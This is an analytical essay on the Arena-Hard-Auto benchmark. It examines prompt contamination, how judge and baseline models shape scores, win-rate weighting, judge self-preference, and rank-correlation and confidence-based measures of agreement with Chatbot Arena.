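Much less is known about how the designers selected these prompts. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the code repository, describes the 500 hard prompts as new. The *BenchBuilder* instructions list v0.1, the WildChat set and Arena's hard-prompts category as uses of the procedure, but don't mention v2.0. The old method of taking two prompts from each of 250 topics is unlikely to have produced a set of only code and mathematics unless the designers first restricted the pool to those subjects. The tests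 against random prompts, which are the best evidence for v0.1's selection, therefore may not apply to v2.0.

### A fixed set in public

A live arena constantly receives new questions. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It counts two prompts as duplicates if the similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.7, a threshold the analysts set by reading examples. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day. Many of the repeats were greetings or favourite test questions. The share of new prompts fell sharply in the week of 8 August, when an update to GPT-4o came out and many visitors asked it about "strawberry". Fewer than 1% of all prompts resembled questions in widely used benchmarks, so a model that had memorised those benchmarks would gain little in the arena.

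Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts are fixed and public, so companies that gather training text from the web may pick them up by accident. Some companies had already received a few of them when visitors typed them into Arena and the site passed them on to hosted models. Leakage can raise a score even though open-ended prompts have no answer key to memorise, because a developer can train a model on strong answers to these prompts. Even without such training, a developer who always keeps the checkpoint that does best on the same 500 prompts will gradually end up with a model better suited to them than to other requests.

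Arena's post lists freshness among the properties a benchmark should have, alongside agreement with human preference and the ability to separate models, and it closes with the promise to "expect frequent new benchmarks". The promise was plausible because BenchBuilder is automated and can be run again on newer prompts at modest cost. But only one major new version followed, about a year later. Yorke was still working with v2.0 in October 2026, about two and a half years after the promise.

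Critics reported that a model could gain 112% from training on arena data. In 2025 the arena's operator, LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this gain came from Arena-Hard, "a static benchmark with 500 data points", and so proves nothing about the arena. That objection is fair, but the result is a problem for Arena-Hard, because training on data from the source of its prompts more than doubled a model's score. The figure alone does not show whether the model had seen very similar prompts or had only practised the kind of request that Arena's users make.

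Frequent updates would also have had a drawback, because each new set of prompts makes earlier scores obsolete until someone reruns the older models. A developer who wants to compare this week's checkpoint with last month's needs the prompts to stay the same. Leakage matters less for this comparison, because two checkpoints from one training run have usually been trained on much the same text, so any leaked prompts should help both about equally. Rival companies' models are trained on different text, so leaked prompts could help one model more than another.

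## How does a judge model stand in for the voters?

Arena-Hard-Auto replaces an arena's many voters with one judge model and its many opponents with one baseline model. Changing either the judge or the baseline can change the ranking.

### From two answers to two verdicts

One of the hard prompts in v2.0 is a competitive programming problem with three examples of input and correct output. In Yorke's experiments, GPT-4.1 mini, the tested model, and o3-mini, the baseline, each wrote a program to solve it. The judge, GPT-4.1, received the problem and both programs, labeled "assistant A" and "assistant B".

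Under the instructions, which Li and colleagues print in full, the judge first writes its own solution and checks both answers for mistakes. It then assesses whether each answer is helpful, relevant, concise and, if the task calls for it, creative, and identifies any useful information that is missing. If a prompt is ambiguous, an answer that asks for clarification counts as more helpful than one that guesses. The judge gives its verdict only after explaining its assessment. It judges each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, so 500 prompts yield 1,000 verdicts per tested model.

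The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the programs but does not run them. It gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win over o3-mini, but when Yorke ran the programs, GPT-4.1 mini's failed all three examples and o3-mini's passed all three. GPT-4.1 preferred the working program when its instructions put accuracy first, and also when Yorke repeated the original test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred it under the original instructions too. One case cannot show how often such mistakes happen. A visitor to an arena could have caught this one by running the code, though visitors are not required to do so.

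Yorke also tried shorter instructions that asked for only a verdict, without a solution or explanation. The share of prompts without a winner rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about four points. A prompt has no winner if its two verdicts cancel out, so these figures include prompts on which the judge preferred whichever answer came first. That preference may account for some of the increase. The shorter version also dropped several other instructions, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause.

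### Strong wins count three times

In Arena-Hard-Auto's scoring, a strong win is worth three times as much as a slight one, and a tie gives each side half a win. Suppose a model receives ten verdicts:

| Verdict | Number | Wins for the tested model | Wins for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong win | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Slight win | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tie | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slight loss | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Strong loss | 1 | 0 | 3 |
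| Total | 10 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

The score is 9.5/16, or 59.4%. If every verdict counted once, it would be 5.5/10, or 55%.

The designers chose this weighting because it penalizes big losses more than small ones, and they found that this helped separate models. It also means the reported "win rate" is not the share of battles a model wins. A model with three strong wins and seven slight losses scores 9/16, or 56%, despite losing most of its battles.

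The score also depends on how readily the judge rates a difference as strong. A judge that picked the same winners in the table but rated every win as slight would lower the score from 59.4% to 55%. For the same reason, swapping the order of the answers doesn't always cancel a preference for the first one. The two verdicts balance if the judge rates the tested model slightly better when its answer comes first and slightly worse when it comes second. But if the first rating is "much better" instead, the model gets three of the four wins.

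Other weights give very different numbers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a dataset of GPT-4's verdicts on 72 models, spaces the five verdicts evenly from 0 for a strong loss to 1 for a strong win. On this scale, GPT-4o averages 0.668 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 0.666, compared with 79.2% and 79.3% on Li and colleagues' leaderboard. Much of the drop comes from slight wins, which earn only 0.75 here. The two models also change places, though they are nearly tied on both scales.

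### A single opponent

Like Arena, Arena-Hard-Auto fits a Bradley–Terry model to its battles, then converts each model's strength back into a win rate against the baseline. With only one opponent, this calculation returns the win rate it started with. With the baseline's strength set to 0, the best-fitting strength s for a model with weighted win rate w is

s = ln(w / (1 − w))

For the ten verdicts above, s is ln(9.5/6.5), or 0.38, which converts back to 59.4%. A model with a higher win rate always has a higher strength, so both measures produce the same ranking. Arena says the fit gives more stable results than the plain win rate, but it's hard to see why it would, since no other model's battles affect this model's score. The fit does matter under style control, where all the battles together determine how much length and formatting count.

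In an arena, by contrast, voters compare a model with many opponents, and the opponents' results against each other also help determine its rank, so an unusual result against one opponent has less influence. Voters also compare strong models with others of about the same strength, and these comparisons are the most informative about small differences.

A fixed baseline gradually loses this advantage as new models overtake it. Suppose one model is 0.2 stronger than another, which is about 35 points on Arena's scale. If the weaker model is as strong as the baseline, the two models' win rates against it are 50% and 55%. If the weaker model already wins 95% of the time, the stronger one wins 95.9%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to less than one. Chance variation also shrinks near 100%, but not as much, so it would take about six times as many prompts to tell the two models apart.

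The top five models on Li and colleagues' v0.1 leaderboard score between 77.6% and 79.3%. Compression explains only part of this clustering, because a small difference in strength still changes the score about two-thirds as much at 79% as at 50%. The five models were probably also close in strength. The scale suited later models even less well. In the Stanford AIMS Lab data, OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, averages 0.79, which is higher than the 0.75 a model would get for winning every comparison slightly.

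The baseline can also be too strong. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of v2.0. They also had the judges compare all 231 pairs of models, which gave a fuller ranking to check the baselines against. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. It beat all 21 others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts were of little use for ranking the other models against each other.

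A prompt counts as informative about two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. With o3 as the baseline, 45% of the comparisons were informative, and with o3-mini 61% were, the highest share for any baseline. The ranking based on o3 put 210 of the 231 pairs in the same order as the full comparison, by conversion from its Kendall's tau of 0.818. The ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked open-weight model from Google, matched on the most pairs, 226, and the one based on o3-mini matched on 225. Very weak baselines also did badly, but for the opposite reason, since nearly every model beats them.

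Even with a good baseline, v2.0 has too few prompts to reliably separate closely matched models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model does better than another on 55% of informative prompts, a benchmark needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3.

### When preferences run in a circle

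Ranking models by their results against one opponent assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to the baseline and the baseline to B, it also prefers A to B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval, another automatic benchmark that compares models with a fixed baseline. For several sets of three models, it measured the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences were not transitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share ranged from 4% when the three models were far apart to 8% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21–23% in every set.

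Part of the cause was a preference for one position. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, changing the order of the answers changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of the prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some circles on prompts where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge uses different criteria for different pairs. For example, it might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for completeness.

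Most of these circles disappeared when the results were averaged over the whole benchmark. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no three that beat each other in a circle overall, although some win rates weren't fully consistent with each other. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. A Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so chance could explain some of that difference.

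The rankings still depended on the baseline. When each of the 20 models took a turn as the baseline, only four models kept the same rank every time. This is a strict test, because a model counts as unstable if it moves by one place in just one of the 20 rankings. Chance and badly matched baselines would cause such moves even with a perfectly consistent judge.

Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist slightly reduced the number of circles. Asking the judge to reason first made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but produced more circles, and so did allowing ties. Arena-Hard-Auto does both, but Xu and colleagues didn't test its instructions. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes removing inconsistent preferences from the data used to train judges, also describes the gains from new instructions as limited.

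Xu and colleagues improved agreement further by having every model play every other, as in a round-robin tournament, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With answer length taken into account, the Spearman correlation with Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, a modest gain for judging 190 pairs of models instead of 19. They also tested a version that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model with opponents near its estimated level. Placing a new model among 20 others this way takes about five pairings, and the results were almost as good.

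### Which judges agreed with the voters?

The project's description of v0.1, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, emphasizes how well the benchmark correlates with Arena and separates models. Both properties depend on the judge. Li and colleagues had four models judge the same answers and compared the resulting rankings of 20 models with Arena's English ranking of April 2024. "Clearly ordered pairs" are pairs of models whose confidence intervals do not overlap.

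| Judge | Spearman correlation with Arena | Clearly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.2% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.0% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.5% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined | 96.5% | 89.5% |

The table shows how much the choice of judge could matter, but it is no guide to choosing one today because these judges are obsolete. The difference between GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro is small, since moving just one model five places in a list of 20 lowers a perfect correlation by about two points. The drop to Claude 3 Opus is far larger, even though it was one of the strongest chat models of the time. Its ranking clearly separated about as many pairs of models as Gemini's did, so clear separation does not show that the order matches the voters'.

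Arena's developers read verdicts on which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus disagreed. Claude rarely called one answer "significantly better". It sometimes missed small errors and treated those it did spot as minor, even in code and maths, where one slip can ruin the result. This leniency narrows the range of scores and helps the models that make the most mistakes. With Claude as the judge, several weaker models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, ranked above the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Length may have contributed, since Claude also rewarded detailed answers more.

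Some disagreements between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo as judges were matters of taste. On a coding question, for example, Claude might choose the simpler program because it taught the user more, while GPT-4-Turbo chose the more practical one. Arena's developers thought GPT-4-Turbo's view was probably closer to the average user's. They report that the two judges agreed 80% of the time, counting verdicts one step apart, such as a tie and a slight win, as agreement.

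Combining judges can cancel out errors they don't share. The combination of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on both measures in the table. However, its correlation was only 1.3 points above Gemini's alone, and it needs twice as many verdicts.

Newer judges also differ. On v2.0, Yorke found that GPT-4.1 mini's score changed by only 0.2 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, but fell by four points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. These were single runs with one tested model, so they cannot show how the whole ranking would change.

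Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared how much the choice of judge and the choice of baseline affect agreement with Arena's rankings, measured by Kendall's tau. Agreement varied by up to 0.18 across their five judges, all open-weight models. For any one judge, it varied by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baseline. They conclude that the baseline matters as much as the judge, and often more. The "often more" is doubtful because they tried 22 baselines and only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger set are usually further apart. Still, developers who choose a judge carefully but accept the benchmark's default baseline are probably neglecting a choice that matters about as much.

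### Leaning towards their own family

A judge may also favour models from its own company. Arena's developers saw signs of this in 2024, when Claude models generally scored higher with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, though it still ranked a version of GPT-4-Turbo above itself.

Li and colleagues looked for the same tendency in GPT-4-Turbo by comparing its ranking with Arena's ranking on hard prompts. GPT-4-Turbo ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than the voters did, and four Claude models an average of one place lower. (The paper gives the Claude average as 0.8, apparently because it divides by five instead of four.) Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reversed both shifts, leaving the OpenAI models an average of 0.4 places lower than in the voters' ranking and the Claude models half a place higher.

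Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the combined judges are less biased. The averages are closer to zero, but the individual rankings are no closer to Arena's. The nine models' ranks differ from their Arena ranks by a total of seven places with GPT-4-Turbo alone and eight with the combination, which ranks Claude 2.1 three places too high. With so few models, either pattern could be partly due to chance. A gap between a judge and the voters also doesn't prove favouritism, because the judge might give more weight to accuracy and less to style.

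The judging procedure could plausibly produce such a bias. The judge compares both answers with its own solution, and models from one company may share gaps in knowledge. If the judge and a related model make the same mistake, the model's answer will match the judge's solution and the judge will miss the error. A judge from another company is more likely to detect it.

Taking the baseline from another company would not remove the problem. Suppose an OpenAI judge favours OpenAI's answers. If the baseline is also from OpenAI, rival models lose battles they should win, while OpenAI's own models are compared with it on equal terms. If the baseline comes from another company, OpenAI's models win battles they should lose. In both cases, OpenAI's models score too high relative to the others.

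### The judge and baseline in version 2.0

According to Yorke, the project's documentation for v2.0 lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative for the convenience of people who use OpenAI's API. But GPT-4.1 was the default in the version of the code that Yorke used, so anyone who ran it without changing the settings would not get the official judge. A v2.0 score therefore means little unless its publisher names the judge.

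Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results support using o3-mini as the baseline for the hard prompts, at least for the 22 models they tested, most of them from 2024 and early 2025. They stress that a baseline works best when it is about as strong as the models being ranked, so the right choice changes as models improve. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than o3-mini, so their scores should be bunching together near the top, as happened with v0.1. A stronger baseline would spread them out again, but the judge would have to compare every model already on the leaderboard with the new baseline.

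## How is agreement with an arena measured?

Which judge or baseline best reproduces Arena's ranking depends partly on how agreement is measured. The usual measures, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, use only the order of the models. Li and colleagues added three measures that also use the uncertainty in the scores.

### Comparing two orders

Spearman's correlation is based on how far each model's rank on one list is from its rank on the other. For n models without ties, with d as the difference between a model's two ranks,

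ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. If C pairs are in the same order on both lists and D pairs are in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau both run from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for identical ones. Papers often print them as percentages, but a Spearman correlation of 90% does not mean that 90% of the models or pairs are in the same order. Kendall's tau can be converted into the share of pairs in the same order, which is (1 + τ)/2. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their v2.0 rankings with Arena's, tau averaged 0.48 across the different baselines, so an average of 74% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% expected from random ordering.

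Neither ρ nor τ gives extra weight to the top of the list. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models exactly as Arena does, except that it reverses the top five. Those five ranks are off by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the squared differences add up to 40 and ρ is 1 − 240/7,980, or 0.97. Only 10 of the 190 pairs are reversed, so τ is (180 − 10)/190, or 0.89. Despite these high correlations, a developer who trusted the benchmark to find the best model would pick the one that Arena ranks fifth.

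Rank correlations also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Reversing the top five models on Arena's late-November board would give a correlation of 0.97 with the original ranking, however far apart their scores were. The first and fifth models are 20 points apart, so the leader should win 53% of their battles, and the reversal would be a minor error. If they were 200 points apart, the leader should win 76%, and the reversal would be a serious error.

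### Three measures that use uncertainty

The table shows four invented models with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Arena score | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1300 ±5 | 65% ±2 |
| B | 1280 ±5 | 70% ±2 |
| C | 1276 ±5 | 58% ±2 |
| D | 1240 ±5 | 57% ±2 |

The two orders differ only in that A and B change places, so ρ is 0.8 and τ is 0.67.

**Separability** is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. On the benchmark, only C and D overlap, so it separates five of the six pairs, or 83%. Arena also separates 83%, but its overlapping pair is B and C. Separability does not compare the ranking with a reference, so a benchmark that ranked all the models in reverse order could still score 100% if no intervals overlapped.

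**Agreement with confidence**, as LMSYS defined it in April 2024, compares the benchmark with the reference on only the pairs of models that the reference separates. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates it in the same order, −1 if in the opposite order, and 0 if the benchmark does not separate it. The result is the average of these scores.

**The pair rank Brier score** treats the benchmark as a forecaster. It assumes that the error in each score follows a normal distribution, with a spread estimated by the bootstrap. The forecast that model i is better than model j is then

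f = Φ((s_i − s_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where s is a benchmark score, σ is its standard error, and Φ converts the result into a probability. A margin of ±2 corresponds to a standard error of about 1.02, so C's one-point lead over D becomes Φ(0.69), or 76%. The outcome o is 1 if Arena scores model i higher and 0 if it scores model j higher. Over N pairs,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25.

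| Pair | Arena | Benchmark | Agreement | Forecast for the first model | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A ahead | B ahead | −1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A, C | A ahead | A ahead | +1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A, D | A ahead | A ahead | +1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B, C | not separated | B ahead | not counted | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B, D | B ahead | B ahead | +1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C, D | C ahead | not separated | 0 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

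The agreement is 2/5, or 40%, and the Brier score is 1.06/6, or 0.177.

If the benchmark had fewer prompts and its margins were ±5 instead of ±2, the rank correlations would stay the same, but separability would fall from 83% to 33% and agreement would halve to 20%. The Brier score would improve slightly, to 0.166, because the forecast for the pair the benchmark gets wrong would be less extreme. LMSYS wanted a measure with this property. Exaggerated forecasts also worsen the Brier score. If a benchmark is right about 70% of a certain kind of pair, forecasts of 70% give an average score of 0.21, and forecasts of 100% give 0.30.

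A weakness of the Brier score is that it treats Arena's order as fact even when Arena's votes don't show which of two models is better. B leads C by only four Arena points. If C had led by four instead, the benchmark's Brier score would have been 0.34, although the votes would not have shown that C was better.

### MT-Bench: similar order, little confidence

These measures can differ widely on real data. In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 89.9% between MT-Bench's ranking of 20 models and Arena's. MT-Bench's separability was only 22.6% (43 of 190 pairs), and its agreement with confidence was 26.6%. It put the models in roughly the right order, but with only 80 questions, its intervals were wide and overlapped for the other 147 pairs. A developer using MT-Bench to choose between two similar checkpoints would usually get no clear answer.

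Such a low agreement score could mean that a benchmark often contradicts Arena or that it rarely separates models. MT-Bench's score was low mostly because it rarely separated models, and LMSYS describes its forecasts as underconfident. In the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, MT-Bench has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval (0.09 compared with 0.11), even though AlpacaEval separated 83.2% of pairs and its agreement was 81.2%. As in the invented example, low confidence limited the penalty for wrong forecasts.

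The LMSYS post mixes different metrics when it states that MT-Bench's agreement with Arena "drops from 91.3% to 22.6%" once confidence intervals are considered. The 91.3% is MT-Bench's Spearman correlation at the time, and the 22.6% is its separability. The post's table gives the agreement as 26.1%.

### Which pairs count towards agreement?

Li and colleagues' paper defines agreement differently from the post. It scores a pair 0 if either benchmark fails to separate it, then averages over all pairs. Under this definition, agreement cannot exceed the separability of either benchmark. Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 separated 87.4% of pairs and Arena 85.8%, so the highest possible agreement would be 85.8%, but the revised paper reports 90.9%. MT-Bench's reported agreement is also higher than its separability.

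The post's definition allows such results because it divides by fewer pairs. *Arena Learning* (2024), which describes a way to train models on simulated arena battles, uses the same definition.

The published percentages suggest that Li and colleagues also calculated agreement this way. An average over 190 pairs has to be a whole number divided by 190, but the first version's agreement of 89.1% falls between 169/190 (88.9%) and 170/190 (89.5%). All three agreement scores in that version fit a total of 165 pairs. MT-Bench's 26.1% is 43/165, AlpacaEval's 81.2% is 134/165, and Arena-Hard-Auto's 89.1% is 147/165. Arena's separability of 85.8% corresponds to 163 of the 190 pairs, and a second round of resampling could explain the small difference. The definitive check would be the code, which is in a notebook linked from the project's description, as copied by Ecosyste.ms.

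If the denominator of 165 is right, MT-Bench must have put all 43 pairs it separated in Arena's order, because its agreement score is 43/165. Arena-Hard-Auto with Claude 3 Opus as the judge separated 159 pairs, but its agreement score of 66.7% is only 110/165, so it must have confidently reversed Arena's order on at least 12 pairs. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it did so on at most nine.

The number of pairs that count also changes as Arena collects votes and separates more models. Raju and colleagues used Arena's results from July 2024 for ten models. Arena separated all 45 pairs, so both definitions give the same agreement. Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 separated 36 of these pairs and scored 75.5%, or 34/45, which means it put 35 pairs in the same order as Arena and reversed one. Raju and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of only 0.187 for this benchmark, which cannot be correct, because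 the correlation would be above 0.4 even if the nine remaining pairs were all reversed.

### Overlapping intervals are a rough test

Like Arena's leaderboard, separability treats two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap, so it can miss real differences. If two scores have independent errors and equally wide 95% intervals, the gap between the scores must be about 40% larger to prevent overlap than to be significant in a direct test of the difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the overlap rule.

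On LMSYS's April 2024 leaderboard, for example, the intervals of Gemini 1.0 Pro (16.1% to 19.5%) and Tulu 2 DPO 70B (13.6% to 16.2%) overlap by 0.1 points, even though their scores differ by 2.8 points and the margin of error on that difference is only about 2.1 points.

Because the overlap rule is stricter than direct tests, it wrongly separates fewer pairs of equally good models. If all 20 models were equally good, direct tests at the 95% level would separate nine or ten of the 190 pairs on average, while the overlap rule would separate about one.

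The rule is less strict for the baseline model, whose score is 50% by definition and therefore has no interval. Claude 3 Sonnet's interval ended at 49.0%, so a gap of 3.2 points was enough to separate it from the baseline. Two models with intervals as wide as Claude 3 Sonnet's would have to be about 4.3 points apart to be separated.

The intervals also vary from one calculation to the next. In the later leaderboard copied by Ecosyste.ms, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Tulu have the same scores as before, but Gemini's interval runs from 16.6% to 20.0% and Tulu's from 13.4% to 16.3%. The intervals no longer overlap, so this pair now counts as separated. LMSYS used only 100 rounds of resampling, so each end of an interval depended on the two or three most extreme rounds.

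More bootstrap rounds would make the intervals more stable, but the intervals would still not account for how much the scores would change if the models wrote new answers or the judge evaluated the same answers again. The bootstrap also resamples single comparisons, although each prompt produces two. If the two verdicts were always the same, the 1,000 verdicts would contain only as much information as 500, and the correct interval would be about 40% wider. The two verdicts sometimes differ, so the effect is smaller. Narrower intervals raise separability and usually agreement, even if the benchmark is no better.

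### Twenty models are a small sample

The 190 pairs come from only 20 models, and each model is in 19 of them, so they provide less evidence than 190 independent comparisons would. If a benchmark puts Arena's top model last and ranks the rest correctly, 19 pairs are reversed, Spearman's correlation falls to 0.71 and Kendall's falls to 0.80. A single model can therefore cause a difference of a few percentage points in agreement between two benchmarks.

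*SlopBench* (2026), which scores models on how repetitive their writing is, shows how uncertain a correlation based on so few models can be. Its automatic scores for 18 models had a Spearman correlation of −0.07 with crowd ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.41. The same type of calculation for MT-Bench's 89.9% gives an interval from roughly 76% to 96%, if the 20 models are treated as a random sample. This interval is only a guide, because the models were chosen from the top models on Arena that also appeared on AlpacaEval's leaderboard.

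Noise in the reference ranking can also lower a correlation. The crowd's ratings in *SlopBench* spanned 209 points, and in a simulation where all 18 models were equally repetitive, chance alone produced most of that spread. No automatic score, however good, could have matched such ratings closely.

Noise limits how well two rankings can correlate. The limit is the geometric mean of their reliabilities, where a ranking's reliability is roughly how well it would correlate with a repeat of itself (*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, 2026). With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the limit is √(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.73. For the eight reliable methods in that study, which ranked 15 models, the limit was at least 0.86, but the actual agreement was far lower. Noise could not explain the difference, so the methods must have been measuring different things. When a benchmark correlates poorly with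 an arena, the same check should be made before attributing the low correlation to the benchmark's prompts or judge.

### A wide range of models raises any correlation

It is easier to rank models that differ greatly in strength, so the choice of models can make a benchmark look better or worse. Suppose two tests measure the same strength, each with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20 Arena points. If the standard deviation of the models' true strengths is σ, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is

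σ² / (σ² + 20²)

The correlation falls from 0.96 when σ is 100 points to 0.50 when σ is 20 points, even though the tests are equally accurate in both cases. Rank correlations fall in much the same way.

The 20 models in Li and colleagues' comparison ranged from 8.6% for Vicuna-33B to 82.6% for GPT-4-Turbo on Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1, and almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order. This wide range probably explains much of MT-Bench's high correlation. *Arena Learning* compared a simulated arena with the real one on 17 models that spanned 249 Arena points. With GPT-4 as the judge, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.995. In both pairs, the models' Arena intervals overlapped, so the simulation may not have made any real mistake. But this result is little evidence of how well the simulation would rank ten leading models within 26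 points of each other, as on Arena's board in late November 2026.

Fixed thresholds for a good correlation are therefore misleading. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a framework for judging benchmarks, classes a benchmark's average Kendall correlation with similar benchmarks as high above 0.7 and low below 0.4. Adding a few very weak models to the comparison could move a benchmark into a higher category.

A more informative measure would show how agreement depends on the gap between two models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) does this for shortened versions of tests with answer keys. It estimates how far apart two models must be on the full test for the short version to rank them in the same order reliably, usually defined as 80% agreement. For an automatic benchmark, the equivalent would be the smallest Arena lead at which the benchmark ranks at least 80% of pairs in the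 same order as Arena. A developer could compare that lead with the few points that separate today's top models.

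## How closely do automatic benchmarks reproduce arena rankings?

The best automatic benchmarks of 2024 matched Arena's rankings closely in their developers' own tests, with Spearman correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Other teams that tested the same benchmarks mostly found weaker matches. Nearly all of these tests used models that differed widely in strength, and the match can be much looser among models of similar strength.

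### Four versions of one correlation

Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1's headline correlation of 98.6% is the highest of four that Li and colleagues report for the same 20 models. The four use different Arena rankings as the reference, and some involve style control, which estimates a model's strength with answer length and formatting held equal. The last column, converted from Kendall's tau, shows how many of the 190 model pairs the benchmark and Arena put in opposite orders.

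| Arena ranking used as the reference | Style control on the benchmark | Spearman correlation | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | no | 0.932 | 19 |
| Hard English prompts | no | 0.967 | 12 |
| Hard English prompts, with style control | no | 0.949 | 14 |
| Hard English prompts, with style control | yes | 0.986 | 6 |

The first row is relevant to a developer who wants to forecast a model's place on the general English leaderboard. That leaderboard also counts votes on easy prompts, although the benchmark contains no easy prompts.

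In the second row, the voters and the judge model assess the same kind of prompt. This is a fairer test of the judge, since a good ranking on hard prompts should sometimes differ from the general ranking. But using hard prompts also favours Arena-Hard over its rivals, because Arena selects its hard prompts by the same seven qualities that BenchBuilder uses.

Most of Arena-Hard's lead over AlpacaEval in ordering models depends on which arena ranking is used as the reference. In Li and colleagues' own figures, the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.919 with the general English ranking and reversed 21 pairs of models, only two more than Arena-Hard. Against the style-controlled ranking on hard prompts, its correlation fell to 0.881 and it reversed 28 pairs, twice as many as Arena-Hard without style control.

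The last two rows show the effect of style control. Applying it only to Arena's ranking lowers the correlation, because the benchmark's scores still include any credit the judge gives for length and formatting. Applying it to both removes more than half of the remaining reversals. This comparison is reasonable because both rankings then estimate the same thing. Li and colleagues also fitted the benchmark's adjustment to the judge's verdicts rather than to Arena's ranking, so they did not tune it to match Arena.

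In the same comparison, AlpacaEval scored 0.881 and MT-Bench 0.907. Arena-Hard's 0.949 without style control is closer to a like-for-like figure than its 0.986 with style control, because AlpacaEval adjusts for length but not formatting, and MT-Bench makes no adjustment.

The paper calls the 98.6% a correlation in its abstract and agreement in its conclusion. Both are correct, because agreement with confidence in the last row is also 98.6%. But the agreement scores in that comparison are all consistent with a total of 142 pairs, while Arena separated 163 pairs in the general English ranking. Arena apparently separated fewer pairs on hard prompts with style control, perhaps because it had fewer votes on them. The agreement scores exclude the pairs Arena could not separate, which are likely to be the closest pairs and therefore the ones a benchmark is most likely to get wrong.

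### What the rivals' developers found

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4-Turbo as both the judge and the baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what its win rates would be if both answers were equally long. On 38 models, this adjustment raised the Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which they believed was the highest of any benchmark at the time. The improvement is plausible but not certain, since a bootstrap test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

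*WildBench* (2024) introduces a benchmark of the same name with 1,024 tasks from the WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations. For each task, the judge receives a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay has the requested length. The benchmark also uses a strong, a middling and a weak baseline model. On 14 models, its best version had a correlation of 0.982 with Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, compared with 0.965 for Arena-Hard.

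That comparison slightly favors WildBench, because 0.982 is the highest correlation among eight versions of its pairwise score, all tested on the same 14 models. The version that averages the three baselines has a correlation of 0.978. The Kendall correlations imply that this version orders four of the 91 model pairs differently from Arena, while Arena-Hard orders five differently. A difference of one pair is too small to justify preferring either benchmark.

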